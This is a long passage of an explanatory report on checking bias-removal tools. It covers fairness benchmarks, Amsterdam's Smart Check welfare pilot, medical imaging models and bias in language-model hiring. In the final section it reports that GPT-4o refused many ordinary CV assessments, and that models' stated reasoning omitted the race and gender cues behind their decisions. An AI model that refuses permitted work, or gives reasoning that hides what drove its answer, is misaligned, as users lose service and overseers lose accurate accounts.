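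Newer methods do better on these tests. *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024) introduced FairHOME, which beat random overwriting in 87.7 per cent of cases and made both fairness and performance worse in 3.8 per cent. The existing methods in the same comparison made both worse in 6.4 to 29.2 per cent of cases. The paper was testing its own method, so a buyer should look for a separate test before relying on the ranking. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that conventional methods consistently did better on real tabular data (records in rows and columns) than methods that try to make a language model's predictions fairer through its prompt and the examples in it.

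### Comparing methods on equal terms

Cruz and Hardt identified two reasons why earlier comparisons had often favoured complicated methods over separate cut-offs. Researchers required exact equality between groups when they used separate cut-offs, but allowed other methods to leave a small gap. The comparisons also started from different models, so a new method could look fairer only because it used a better predictor.

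Suppose a specialised tool produces a model with 80 per cent accuracy and a 5-point gap, while the bank's ordinary model has 82 per cent accuracy and a 15-point gap. Neither model is better on both measures. Cruz and Hardt would first undo the tool's fairness constraint by giving its model whatever group cut-offs make it most accurate, a step they call unprocessing. If its accuracy rises only to 81 per cent, the ordinary model is the better predictor. They would then set group cut-offs that give the ordinary model the same 5-point gap, and check whether it is still more accurate than the tool's model.

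The study covered 11,000 models trained on six datasets, the largest with 2.3 million records. In every case, applying separate cut-offs for each group to the most accurate model matched or beat the other methods at every size of gap between groups, within the margin of error. On three of the five main datasets, that model had come from a fairness method, which had helped by making better predictions.

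The result applies to equal error rates on tabular data. The simple method that did so well also carries the greatest legal risk for a lender, but the lender could still use it as a benchmark. If the lender has the protected attribute for a set of old records, it can calculate what separate cut-offs for each group would have achieved on them, without applying those cut-offs to any real applicant. If the vendor's tool loses much more accuracy to reach the same gap in error rates, the vendor should explain why.

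### Who gains and who loses on tabular data

None of these benchmarks shows whether a gap closed because the disadvantaged group did better or because the other group did worse. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), led by the same Chen, looked at this directly. It applied eight methods to 44 tasks built from five datasets and four kinds of model, and ran each combination 20 times. Thirty-two of the tasks involved a single protected attribute, which gave 256 pairs of method and task.

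The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64.1 per cent of the pairs and fell in 3.1 per cent. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52.0 per cent and rose in 7.4 per cent. The averages for one method of each type show the size of the changes:

| Method | Advantaged group's selection rate | Disadvantaged group's selection rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 34.8% | 14.1 points |
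| Reweighting (training data) | 44.6% | 38.5% | 6.1 points |
| Adversarial training (training objective) | 46.2% | 35.4% | 10.8 points |
| Equalised error rates (final decisions) | 46.5% | 39.2% | 7.3 points |

Adversarial training narrowed the gap mostly by selecting fewer people from the advantaged group. With reweighting, changes in the two groups' selection rates contributed about equally. Chen and colleagues call the pattern zero-sum, which is slightly inaccurate because one group's gain did not have to match the other's loss. Still, the methods usually helped the disadvantaged group.

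However, a higher selection rate is not always an improvement. Among disadvantaged people who did not qualify, the share who got the favourable decision rose in 60.9 per cent of the pairs. This may harm them if, for example, they receive a loan they cannot repay. Among those who did qualify, the share rose in 55.5 per cent of the pairs, which is better evidence of a benefit.

When attributes such as race and sex were combined, the pattern was similar for the most and least privileged groups. The least privileged of four groups gained in 67.9 per cent of cases, and the most privileged lost in 48.8 per cent. The second most privileged group had almost as many gains as losses, so comparing only the top and bottom groups can miss how a tool affects people in the middle.

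Chen and colleagues then tried applying the most effective method only to disadvantaged groups, leaving decisions about everyone else unchanged. For single attributes, this raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 points, compared with 2.3 points when they applied the method to everyone. The disadvantaged group did about as well either way, and the advantaged group no longer lost out. But in 16 of 32 tasks, the gap in selection rates was significantly wider than when the method was applied to everyone. The approach also requires extra approvals, which a bank with a fixed lending budget may not be able to make, and it treats applicants differently according to their group.

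### Levelling down

Suppose a model that checks skin photographs for cancer correctly classifies 94 per cent of light-skinned patients and 88 per cent of dark-skinned patients. After bias removal, those figures fall to 86 and 85 per cent. The gap has shrunk from 6 points to 1, but both groups are worse off. This is called levelling down, a term that also covers cases where only the better-served group loses and nobody gains.

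*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces the problem to how developers choose models. Most fairness measures require groups to be equal without specifying at what level, and developers then pick the most accurate model that meets the requirement. The mathematically optimal solution is often to make results worse for the better-served group, because improving them for the worse-served group may take better data or a better model. The paper notes exceptions, such as models too simple to treat the groups differently.

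*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme form of this in image models. They tested methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. Averaged over 13 labels, such as whether a person is wearing glasses, every existing method they tried reduced accuracy for the worse-served group compared with an ordinary model. Most of these methods still improved the usual fairness scores.

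Large image models can fit their training pictures almost perfectly. A model that makes no mistakes on the training data has no gap in error rates between groups there, so a penalty calculated on that data has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears only with new pictures, where the model has generalised better for one group than for the other. The penalty does not measure this gap, but it can still disturb training and make the model less accurate. Making a model less accurate is an easy way to equalise error rates, since a model that guesses at random has the same error rates for everyone.

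Tabular data usually leave more room for a real trade-off between groups. People with identical loan records may behave differently, so even a good model makes mistakes on its training data, and a method can shift those mistakes between groups. In the 2025 study, the average training error was 9 per cent, and gains and losses followed the same pattern in the training and test data. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why they saw little levelling down. The two studies also emphasised different measures, selection rates for tables and accuracy for images. Their results also differed on a measure they both used, the proportion of true cases that the model recognised. It mostly rose for disadvantaged groups in the tables, while nearly all the existing methods reduced it in the images.

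Zietlow and colleagues got better results by generating varied synthetic pictures of the worse-served group. With 10,000 training images, that group's accuracy rose from 85.7 to 85.9 per cent, but the gap in detection rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A buyer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the more accurate model. When they used the full training set and treated each combination of sex and label as a group, the lowest group accuracy rose from 61.7 to 68.1 per cent, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. They recommend judging a model by its worst-served group and collecting more data on that group.

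### Whether newer methods beat a well-tuned model

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared an ordinary model with 13 other methods on seven image datasets, including faces and skin conditions. They made the comparison fairer by searching for good training settings for every method, including the ordinary model. The work took more than 10,000 hours on high-end processors. With well-chosen settings, the ordinary model often matched or beat the specialised methods, and no specialised method was best on every dataset.

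Levelling down was common in the benchmark. For each method and dataset, Tan and colleagues checked whether both groups did better than with the tuned ordinary model, both did worse, or one gained while the other lost. Together, 12 of the 13 methods improved results for both groups in 22 of 83 cases and made them worse for both in 39. One of these, a penalty method called GapReg, never improved both and harmed both on five of the seven datasets. The exception was RandAugment, which trains on randomly altered copies of the pictures and was not designed to remove bias. It improved results for both groups on all seven datasets.

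A model can score better on fairness while becoming less accurate for the worse-served group. On CelebA, another penalty method raised the score for equal selection rates from 67 to 93 out of 100, but accuracy for that group fell from 83.8 to 77.1 per cent. RandAugment slightly widened the accuracy gap on five of the seven datasets because it helped the better-served group more than the worse-served one. Whether that counts as bias removal depends on whether the bank wants equal results or better results for the people currently served worst.

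Tan and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, without training them for the tasks. Newer systems have since overtaken these models, which included Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 4 Scout. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 had higher average accuracy than the 11-billion-parameter version (76.0 per cent, up from 74.5), but its average gap was also larger (11.1 points, up from 10.1). Switching to a different model family made more difference than choosing a larger model.

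### What a fair test needs

The comparison should begin with the best ordinary model the vendor can build, since a badly trained one makes any tool look good. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers), its step size and the starting weights mattered most for image models. If a vendor spent weeks tuning its own tool but ran the ordinary model on default settings, the comparison mostly measures the effect of tuning.

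The vendor should report each group's results before and after bias removal, as well as the gap between groups. For a loan model, that means the approval rate, the share of good borrowers refused and the share of defaulters approved, all at the cut-off the bank will use. These figures would show any levelling down. They should also cover overlapping groups, such as Black women, wherever there are enough people to measure.

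A vendor that reports only one measure can choose the one that most favours its tool. In the 2022 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, depending on the measure used, the share of scenarios with a significant improvement in fairness ranged from 24 to 59 per cent, and the share with a significant fall in performance ranged from 42 to 66 per cent. The bank should choose several measures before it sees the results.

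*How to be fair?* (2024) points out that when labels are biased, measures of accuracy and fairness are biased too. If loan officers wrongly refused creditworthy Black applicants, a model that approves them will look less accurate when compared with those decisions. An apparent loss of accuracy from making a model fairer may therefore come partly from correcting such errors, although only better outcome data can show how much.

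Small tests can also produce a convincing result by chance. With 200 men and 100 women in a test and approval rates near 50 per cent, the margin of error on the gap is about 12 points, so a fall from 10 points to 4 would be weak evidence of improvement. Repeating the training with different random starts and different divisions of the data shows how much the result varies, and the vendor should report the spread as well as the average. Repetition cannot make up for poor data, though. Cruz and Hardt refused to use two popular datasets, COMPAS because of measurement problems and German Credit because it has only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975. Both were among the five datasets in the 2025 study of tabular data.

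Finally, the vendor needs records that it has not used for training, setting cut-offs or choosing between methods. Tan and colleagues picked the best version of each method on one set of data and then checked it on another. For the 12 methods other than RandAugment, who gained and who lost stayed the same in only 42 of 83 cases. A bank can avoid this by keeping back some recent records and giving the vendor only the inputs, not the outcomes, until the model and its cut-offs are final.

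## Checking whether the improvement survives real use

Passing the tests in the previous section shows that a tool works on past records. In real use, new applicants differ from old ones, staff may treat a live case differently from a test case, and a cut-off that worked for one set of files may work badly for the next. Amsterdam left an unusually full public record of this stage. The city spent about four years on a model for screening welfare applications fairly, tried it on real applicants in 2023, and then abandoned it.

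### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over this first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the purpose was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to return the money.

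The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a contribution for each input and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a score. Its 15 inputs included past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, and a person still made the final decision.

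Amsterdam also consulted widely. Its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member panel of benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some inputs but in March 2022 called for an end to the experiment. The council wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that using the algorithm was therefore disproportionate.

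The city measured fairness by the false positive share, the percentage of everyone in a group who was wrongly flagged, because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

### The first results and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later obtained the code and had the city run further tests. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

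| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, because a larger share of the flags on them were wrong.

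The city's chosen measure understated the problem for people who had done nothing wrong. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate shows that about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. Because the proportion of such people was smaller in the non-Dutch group, a high error rate among them raised the group's false positive share by less. Even if the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70 per cent, a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would have had a 34 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant.

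The city then reweighted the training data using the method described in the previous section. Among past cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse for the other cases. Before the correction, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

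The city corrected only for nationality, and men were still wrongly flagged at a higher rate. Lighthouse Reports also found that the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew after the reweighting. The city had not checked for this, because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

Amsterdam measured the bias of its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the original model's pattern.

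### The 2023 pilot

The sources give different dates for the pilot. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city had planned to start in March 2023. *Researchworthiness*, the city's own entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, puts the pilot between April and July and gives September as the end date for the system. Lighthouse Reports puts the pilot between June and August. The register entry describes the pilot's evaluation as still to come, so its dates were probably a plan. June to August seems more likely, since Lighthouse Reports worked with the outcome data and an August finish fits the September end date.

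The revised model screened nearly 1,600 applications. It wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The original model had wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often. The revised model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, although it was meant to send fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be justified.

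Accounts of the comparison with caseworkers conflict too. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, nobody can tell whether caseworkers would have shown the same gaps with the same applicants.

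The project team wanted about another year of testing, but its manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city put the total cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The decision spared later applicants a faulty system, so in that sense the pilot worked. It also returned them to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back to the old process was also a choice, with its own biases. Members of the Participation Council had also long called that process discriminatory, but did not think this justified adding an algorithm. The city promised a report on staff bias but has postponed it several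 times.

A buyer who looked up Smart Check could easily have missed the result. Its Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still includes two claims from before the pilot: that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better at choosing which applications to investigate.

### What could have reversed the gaps

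The reweighted model was close to parity between nationalities on the earlier data but some way from it in the pilot, so reweighting alone cannot explain the reversal. Something else must have contributed, such as a different mix of applicants, a difference in how staff judged them, or chance.

The mix of cases certainly changed. More than 50 per cent of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in ordinary practice. A model trained on the first group will give scores that are too high in the second. If exactly half the training cases merited investigation, the scores were accurate for those cases, and 7 per cent of ordinary applications merit investigation, then an ordinary application with a score of 0.56 would have about a 9 per cent chance of meriting investigation. Under the same assumptions, the city would have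 needed a cut-off of about 0.94 to flag only applications with a real chance of at least 56 per cent.

Lighthouse Reports found many more wrong flags relative to missed cases in the pilot. This fits the excess of investigations and suggests that the cut-off was too low. A higher cut-off could have fixed that, but it would not necessarily have removed the gaps between groups.

With unchanged error rates, the change in the mix of applicants should have led to more wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot showed fewer. If the reweighted model reached equal false positive shares on data like those in the table, its false positive rate must have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. Nearly all ordinary applicants in both groups have sound applications, so among them the share almost equals the rate and should also have been higher for non-Dutch applicants.

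Subjective labels are harder to confirm or rule out as a cause. A flag counts as wrong only if a staff member decides that the application did not need investigating, and the city admitted that such judgments were open to interpretation. The pilot's gaps went against women and Dutch nationals, as did the caseworkers' own. Staff judgments may therefore have shaped the result, but a match in direction is weak evidence. A proper test would have two people judge the same applications independently, without seeing the applicant's sex or nationality.

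Chance could also have played a part, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 50 of the men and 61 of the women, the gap would be 22 per cent. But the margin of error on that difference of 11 people would be about 20 people, so chance could explain it. If the model had wrongly flagged 200 men and 244 women, the gap would still be 22 per cent, but the difference of 44 would probably be real because the margin would be about 35. Lighthouse Reports published the pilot's results by group with its analysis, so readers can run this check on the actual numbers.

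Correcting for nationality alone can account for the wider gap for parents, which appeared when the city reweighted the data. It does not explain why the excess of wrong flags fell on men after reweighting but on women in the pilot. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model balanced by nationality could still treat migrant women unfairly, which the published comparisons do not test.

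The group totals can therefore show whether the cut-off was too low and how much could be due to chance, but they cannot separate a real change in the model's errors from a change in how staff judged the cases. The totals are also weaker evidence because the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results and ran the tests itself, as privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The model was readable, so staff could see how each input affected a score, but not whether the label it predicted was fair.

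### Whether closing one gap always widens another

After the reweighting, the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants narrowed, but the gap in false discovery rates grew. As the table shows, flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable than flags on Dutch ones. Making the model more reluctant to flag non-Dutch applicants tends to leave only the clearer cases, so those flags become even more reliable.

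Lighthouse Reports compares this to "whack a mole" and writes that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. This claim is stronger than Chouldechova's theorem, which shows that certain gaps cannot all be closed completely at once when base rates differ, but does not rule out shrinking all of them.

Suppose a better model flagged 37 of every 100 Dutch applicants (24 correctly, 13 wrongly) and 50 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants (34 correctly, 16 wrongly). With the base rates in the table, the gap between the groups would fall from about 18 points to 13 in flagging rates, from 18 to 15 in false positive rates, and from 6 to 3 in false discovery rates. The model would also make fewer mistakes in both groups.

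Researchers have seen both patterns in medical data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a change to a set of chest X-rays that narrowed two gaps between white patients and Black patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The gap in false positive rates fell by 68.7 per cent and the gap in false discovery rates by 94.5 per cent. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (2026), a correction to a pneumonia detector reduced the excess of false alarms among women but widened the gap between the sexes in how many true cases it caught. A vendor cannot use the theorem to excuse a widening gap without showing that its own data made the trade-off unavoidable.

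### Corrections that fail at the next hospital

Amsterdam tested one model in one city. Medical imaging allows a broader test, because researchers can correct a model for bias using one hospital's images and then try it on another's. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere. The study covered four diagnostic tasks and measured fairness by age, race, sex, or race and sex together. For most tasks, the fairness gap was the difference between groups in how often the model missed a disease.

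Such models can infer a patient's race, sex or age from an X-ray, and may use it as a shortcut. If a disease is more common among older patients in the training data, a model can score well partly by recognising signs of age. In Boston, several correction methods worked. An ordinary model's rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Corrected models closed that gap and performed about as well overall.

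Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate at other hospitals too, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The relationship was positive but weak in three more, and stronger in the other eight. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of race and sex.

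This is likely because a correction fitted to one hospital relies on links between group and disease that do not hold at another. Yang and colleagues found that the models whose internal data contained the least information about patients' characteristics often stayed fairest at other hospitals. Their earlier preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), suggests that monitoring a model where it is used may be more useful than a guarantee from the developer.

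In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of a model's bias before trying to reduce it. They trained the model to outline the heart using scans from 4,221 white people and only 15 Black people, and scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with an expert's. The median score was 0.896 for white people and 0.846 for Black people. Showing the model the 15 Black people's scans more often during training cut the gap from 0.050 to 0.003, almost entirely by improving results for Black people.

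The same correction did not help on scans of 84 patients at a London hospital. The uncorrected model had a gap of only 0.007 there, and the correction widened it to 0.012 while slightly lowering both groups' scores. None of these gaps was statistically significant, so the test shows that the benefit did not carry over but is too small to show that the correction did harm.

The team had earlier traced much of the original bias to parts of the picture outside the heart, so they used one model to find the heart, cropped the picture, and had a second model draw the outline. Combined with the extra exposure to Black people's scans, this raised the London scores from 0.886 to 0.928 for white patients and from 0.879 to 0.920 for Black patients. The gap between the groups was 0.008, no smaller than the uncorrected model's, but the outlines were clearly better for both.

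Such outside tests are still uncommon. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that sort pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested the model on data from a centre that had not contributed to its training, and accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven broke down their results by the mother's characteristics, and none tested a bias correction on new patients as they arrived.

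Testing a model on another hospital's old records is also different from testing it in use. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* makes this distinction because patients, equipment and the way clinicians work can all change after a model goes live. *FairGen* (2026) introduced a tool that generates medical images to balance training data. It reports mixed fairness results on three outside collections and likewise does not present them as proof that the tool works in clinics.

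### Corrections with better evidence behind them

The best-known repair was to an American health-risk model that used medical costs as a stand-in for need. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in Science that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Working with the manufacturer, they changed the model to predict a combination of cost and health instead of cost alone. On national records, this cut the excess of chronic illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84 per cent. This is strong evidence that predicting cost alone caused the bias. But the published test used past records, so it does not show that more Black patients received extra care.

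Evidence from live use is available for Meta's system for housing ads. The US Justice Department alleged that Meta's software showed housing ads to different groups at different rates, even when the advertiser had not asked for this. Under a 2022 settlement, Meta built a system that repeatedly compares the people who have seen an ad with the people eligible to see it, and adjusts its bids for advertising space to make the two groups more similar. The settlement set numerical targets for sex and estimated race, and required an outside reviewer to check the results.

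Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system independently in 2025 by placing real ads. They found that it reduced the differences between groups on the settlement's measure, but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The measure did not capture this loss because it counted how often Meta showed an ad, not how many different people saw it. The settlement also did not rule out levelling down.

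In each of these cases, the developers either dealt with a known source of the gap or kept measuring the gap itself. The heart-scan team removed the part of the picture that had misled the model, and Obermeyer and colleagues replaced a faulty label. Meta's system measured the result during each campaign and corrected it, so its developers did not need to know what caused the gap. Amsterdam, by contrast, balanced old records but left their subjective labels in place. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on a handful of cases, and only Meta's correction was independently tested in live use.

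Outside access also mattered. Obermeyer and colleagues had a hospital's records and the manufacturer's cooperation, and Meta was under a legal settlement. Few public systems get similar scrutiny. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of real decisions at a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of deployed employment and welfare systems are comparatively rare.

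### Planning a trial

A bank will therefore often have to collect the evidence itself. During a trial of the corrected model, the bank's loan officers should keep assessing the same applications independently, and the uncorrected model should score them in the background. If a gap appears in all three sets of decisions, the applicants or the labels have probably changed. If it appears only with the corrected model, the correction is the more likely cause.

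In a screening system like Amsterdam's, staff should also examine a random sample of the cases that the model did not flag. Otherwise nobody knows how many it missed, and the false positive rate is uncertain too. Lenders have a harder version of this problem, because they see repayment only for approved borrowers, and only after months or years. A short trial can therefore measure selection rates but provides little information about errors.

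The trial has to be large enough to detect the gap that matters. In the smaller example above, the model wrongly flagged 6.25 per cent of men, and its rate for women was 22 per cent higher. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference like that, Amsterdam would have needed about 5,400 men and 5,400 women, nearly seven times the size of its pilot. A bank with fewer applicants can run the trial for longer, but it should decide beforehand what size of gap would make it stop.

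## Checking bias removal in language models

Suppose the bank also uses a language model to screen job applicants. A credit model takes a fixed list of inputs, but a language model is given the whole CV, the job advertisement and the bank's instructions, and any of these can affect how it treats a group. Checking is easier in one respect, because the bank can run its own audit study, using the same CVs under typically male and typically female names, without knowing who would have done the job well.

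### Four remedies and how they work

The simplest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt not to discriminate. Any customer can do this, even without access to the model itself. But the model still receives the name, so the remedy's success depends on how well the model follows the instruction.

An employer can instead use software to replace names and other cues with neutral markers before the model receives the CV. Like deleting race from loan records, this can leave proxies behind.

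Further training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, the developer collects questions, each with a better and a worse answer. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. To reduce gender bias, a developer might include a question that asks which of two teachers is bad at the job but gives no information to decide it. The better answer is "not answerable" and the worse one is "the female teacher".

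The fourth remedy edits the model's activity while it runs. At each layer, a language model represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran models on texts about Black people and white people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction linked to race. The edit moves each new activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction and leaves everything else about it unchanged:

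edited activation = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is the activation's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages are 5 and 1, b is 3. An activation at 4.6 moves down by 1.6 and one at 0.8 moves up by 2.2, so both end at 3. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender, and applied both edits at every layer. Only someone who can run the model's weights can do this, which excludes most customers of closed products.

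### Instructions that fail in realistic tests

Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction could remove race and gender bias from language models' hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks tested this with four instructions, ranging from a reminder of discrimination law to several paragraphs on fair hiring. One explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them. In simple tests, all four seemed to work. Averaged over the instructions, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was under 2 percentage points in each of the four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download).

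The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the prompt included Meta's description, racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points appeared in the interview rates from GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap for Mistral Small, one of the open-weight models, grew from 2 points to 11. Interview rates differed by up to 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and by up to 15 with particular instructions. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

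Small changes to the prompt could remove a gap or bring it back. When the commercial models had to give brief reasoning before answering, the gap under Meta's description disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also limited them to accepting the top 10 per cent of candidates. The models never mentioned race or gender in their reasoning. Passages on Meta's page about people from varied backgrounds might have encouraged the models to favour some groups, so Karvonen and Marks deleted them, but the gaps stayed about the same.

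Part of the contrast may arise because the four open-weight models accepted more candidates in the simple test (86 to 95 per cent) than in the realistic one (40 to 83 per cent). If a model accepts 95 per cent of all candidates and the two groups are equally large, their acceptance rates can differ by at most 10 points, and will usually differ by much less. The instructions may therefore have removed less bias than they appeared to in the simple test. A bank that interviews one applicant in ten should test the model at that acceptance rate.

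Later evidence also counts against relying on instructions. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 CVs in a standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. CVs with female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. When the researchers told the models to disregard the name and gender completely, the gap was still 0.14 points, and the change was not statistically significant. They tried only one wording, so another might work better.

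Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models from 2023 and 2024 with a statement about diversity and fairness, a request for reasons, or both. None of these reduced bias consistently. Asking for reasons also made the models 15 to 40 per cent less likely to hire anyone, so an employer that tried to reduce bias this way could end up interviewing fewer people.

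### What editing the model achieved

Editing worked much better in the tests by Karvonen and Marks. They found the race and gender directions using short, artificial descriptions of people, then applied the edits to models reading real CVs. Gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting and were usually under 1 point. The edit also worked on CVs that had no name but listed an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The artificial descriptions had used names to signal race, so this result suggests the edit affected something more general than the model's reaction to particular names.

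The edit had side effects that varied by model. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Acceptance rates in the realistic test also changed, falling from 39.7 to 32.9 per cent for Mistral Small and rising from 53.5 to 67.0 per cent for Gemma-3 12B.

Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that probably does not explain all of the change in Gemma. Suppose the model had gaps of 12 points for both race and gender, the largest they report when averaging over the instructions. White candidates are half the pool, so raising their rate to that of Black candidates would add 6 points to the overall rate. Raising men's rate to that of women would add another 6. The actual rise was 13.5 points, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient in general. The bank would need to see each group's selection rate before and after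 the edit, as it would for a credit model.

Karvonen and Marks cite an experiment by Nguyen and Tan on two smaller models, in which a similar method cut racial bias by only about half and transferred poorly between prompt templates. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that models often distinguish between groups internally more than tests of their behaviour show. An edited model could therefore pass a name-swapping test and still encode race in a way that affects another task.

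### What remains after names are removed

In the Japanese study, Hoffstedde and colleagues used a filter that found every name, and removing the names eliminated nearly all of women's advantage (0.135 of 0.139 points). But the name was the only sign of gender in these CVs, so without it the male and female versions were identical, and no model could favour one over the other except through random variation. The result shows that names caused the gap, but the study didn't test whether removing them works on CVs that contain other signs of gender.

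GPT-4o unexpectedly refused 42 per cent of the requests in which the filter had replaced the name with a privacy marker, so the estimate covers only the other four models. A bank that adds such a filter should check how many applications still get a proper assessment.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, started with CVs that had no names, which is where the Japanese study ended. They took 100 CVs written for real job advertisements in Singapore and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. They kept the work experience and qualifications the same.

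Language models could easily identify which group each version represented. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone. It identified gender mostly from activities, volunteering and hobbies, and its gender score rose from 0.47 with languages only to 0.98 with all four kinds of cue.

The cues also affected hiring decisions. Across 18 models, CV versions associated with Chinese and Caucasian men tended to rank highest, and those associated with Malay and Indian candidates lowest. In head-to-head comparisons with a CV that had no added cues, the average gap in win rates between the best- and worst-treated groups was 6.5 percentage points. Some of this could reflect the activities themselves, since a robotics club might indicate technical skill. But when the CVs differed only in the languages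 listed, none of which the job required, the Chinese-associated version still won most often in all four models tested.

The cues were deliberately stereotyped, so the study shows what can go wrong but not how often. Still, real CVs are more like these than like the Japanese ones. The bank can check its own filter by asking a language model to guess each applicant's sex or ethnicity from the redacted CV. If the guesses are much better than chance, the filter has left usable cues behind.

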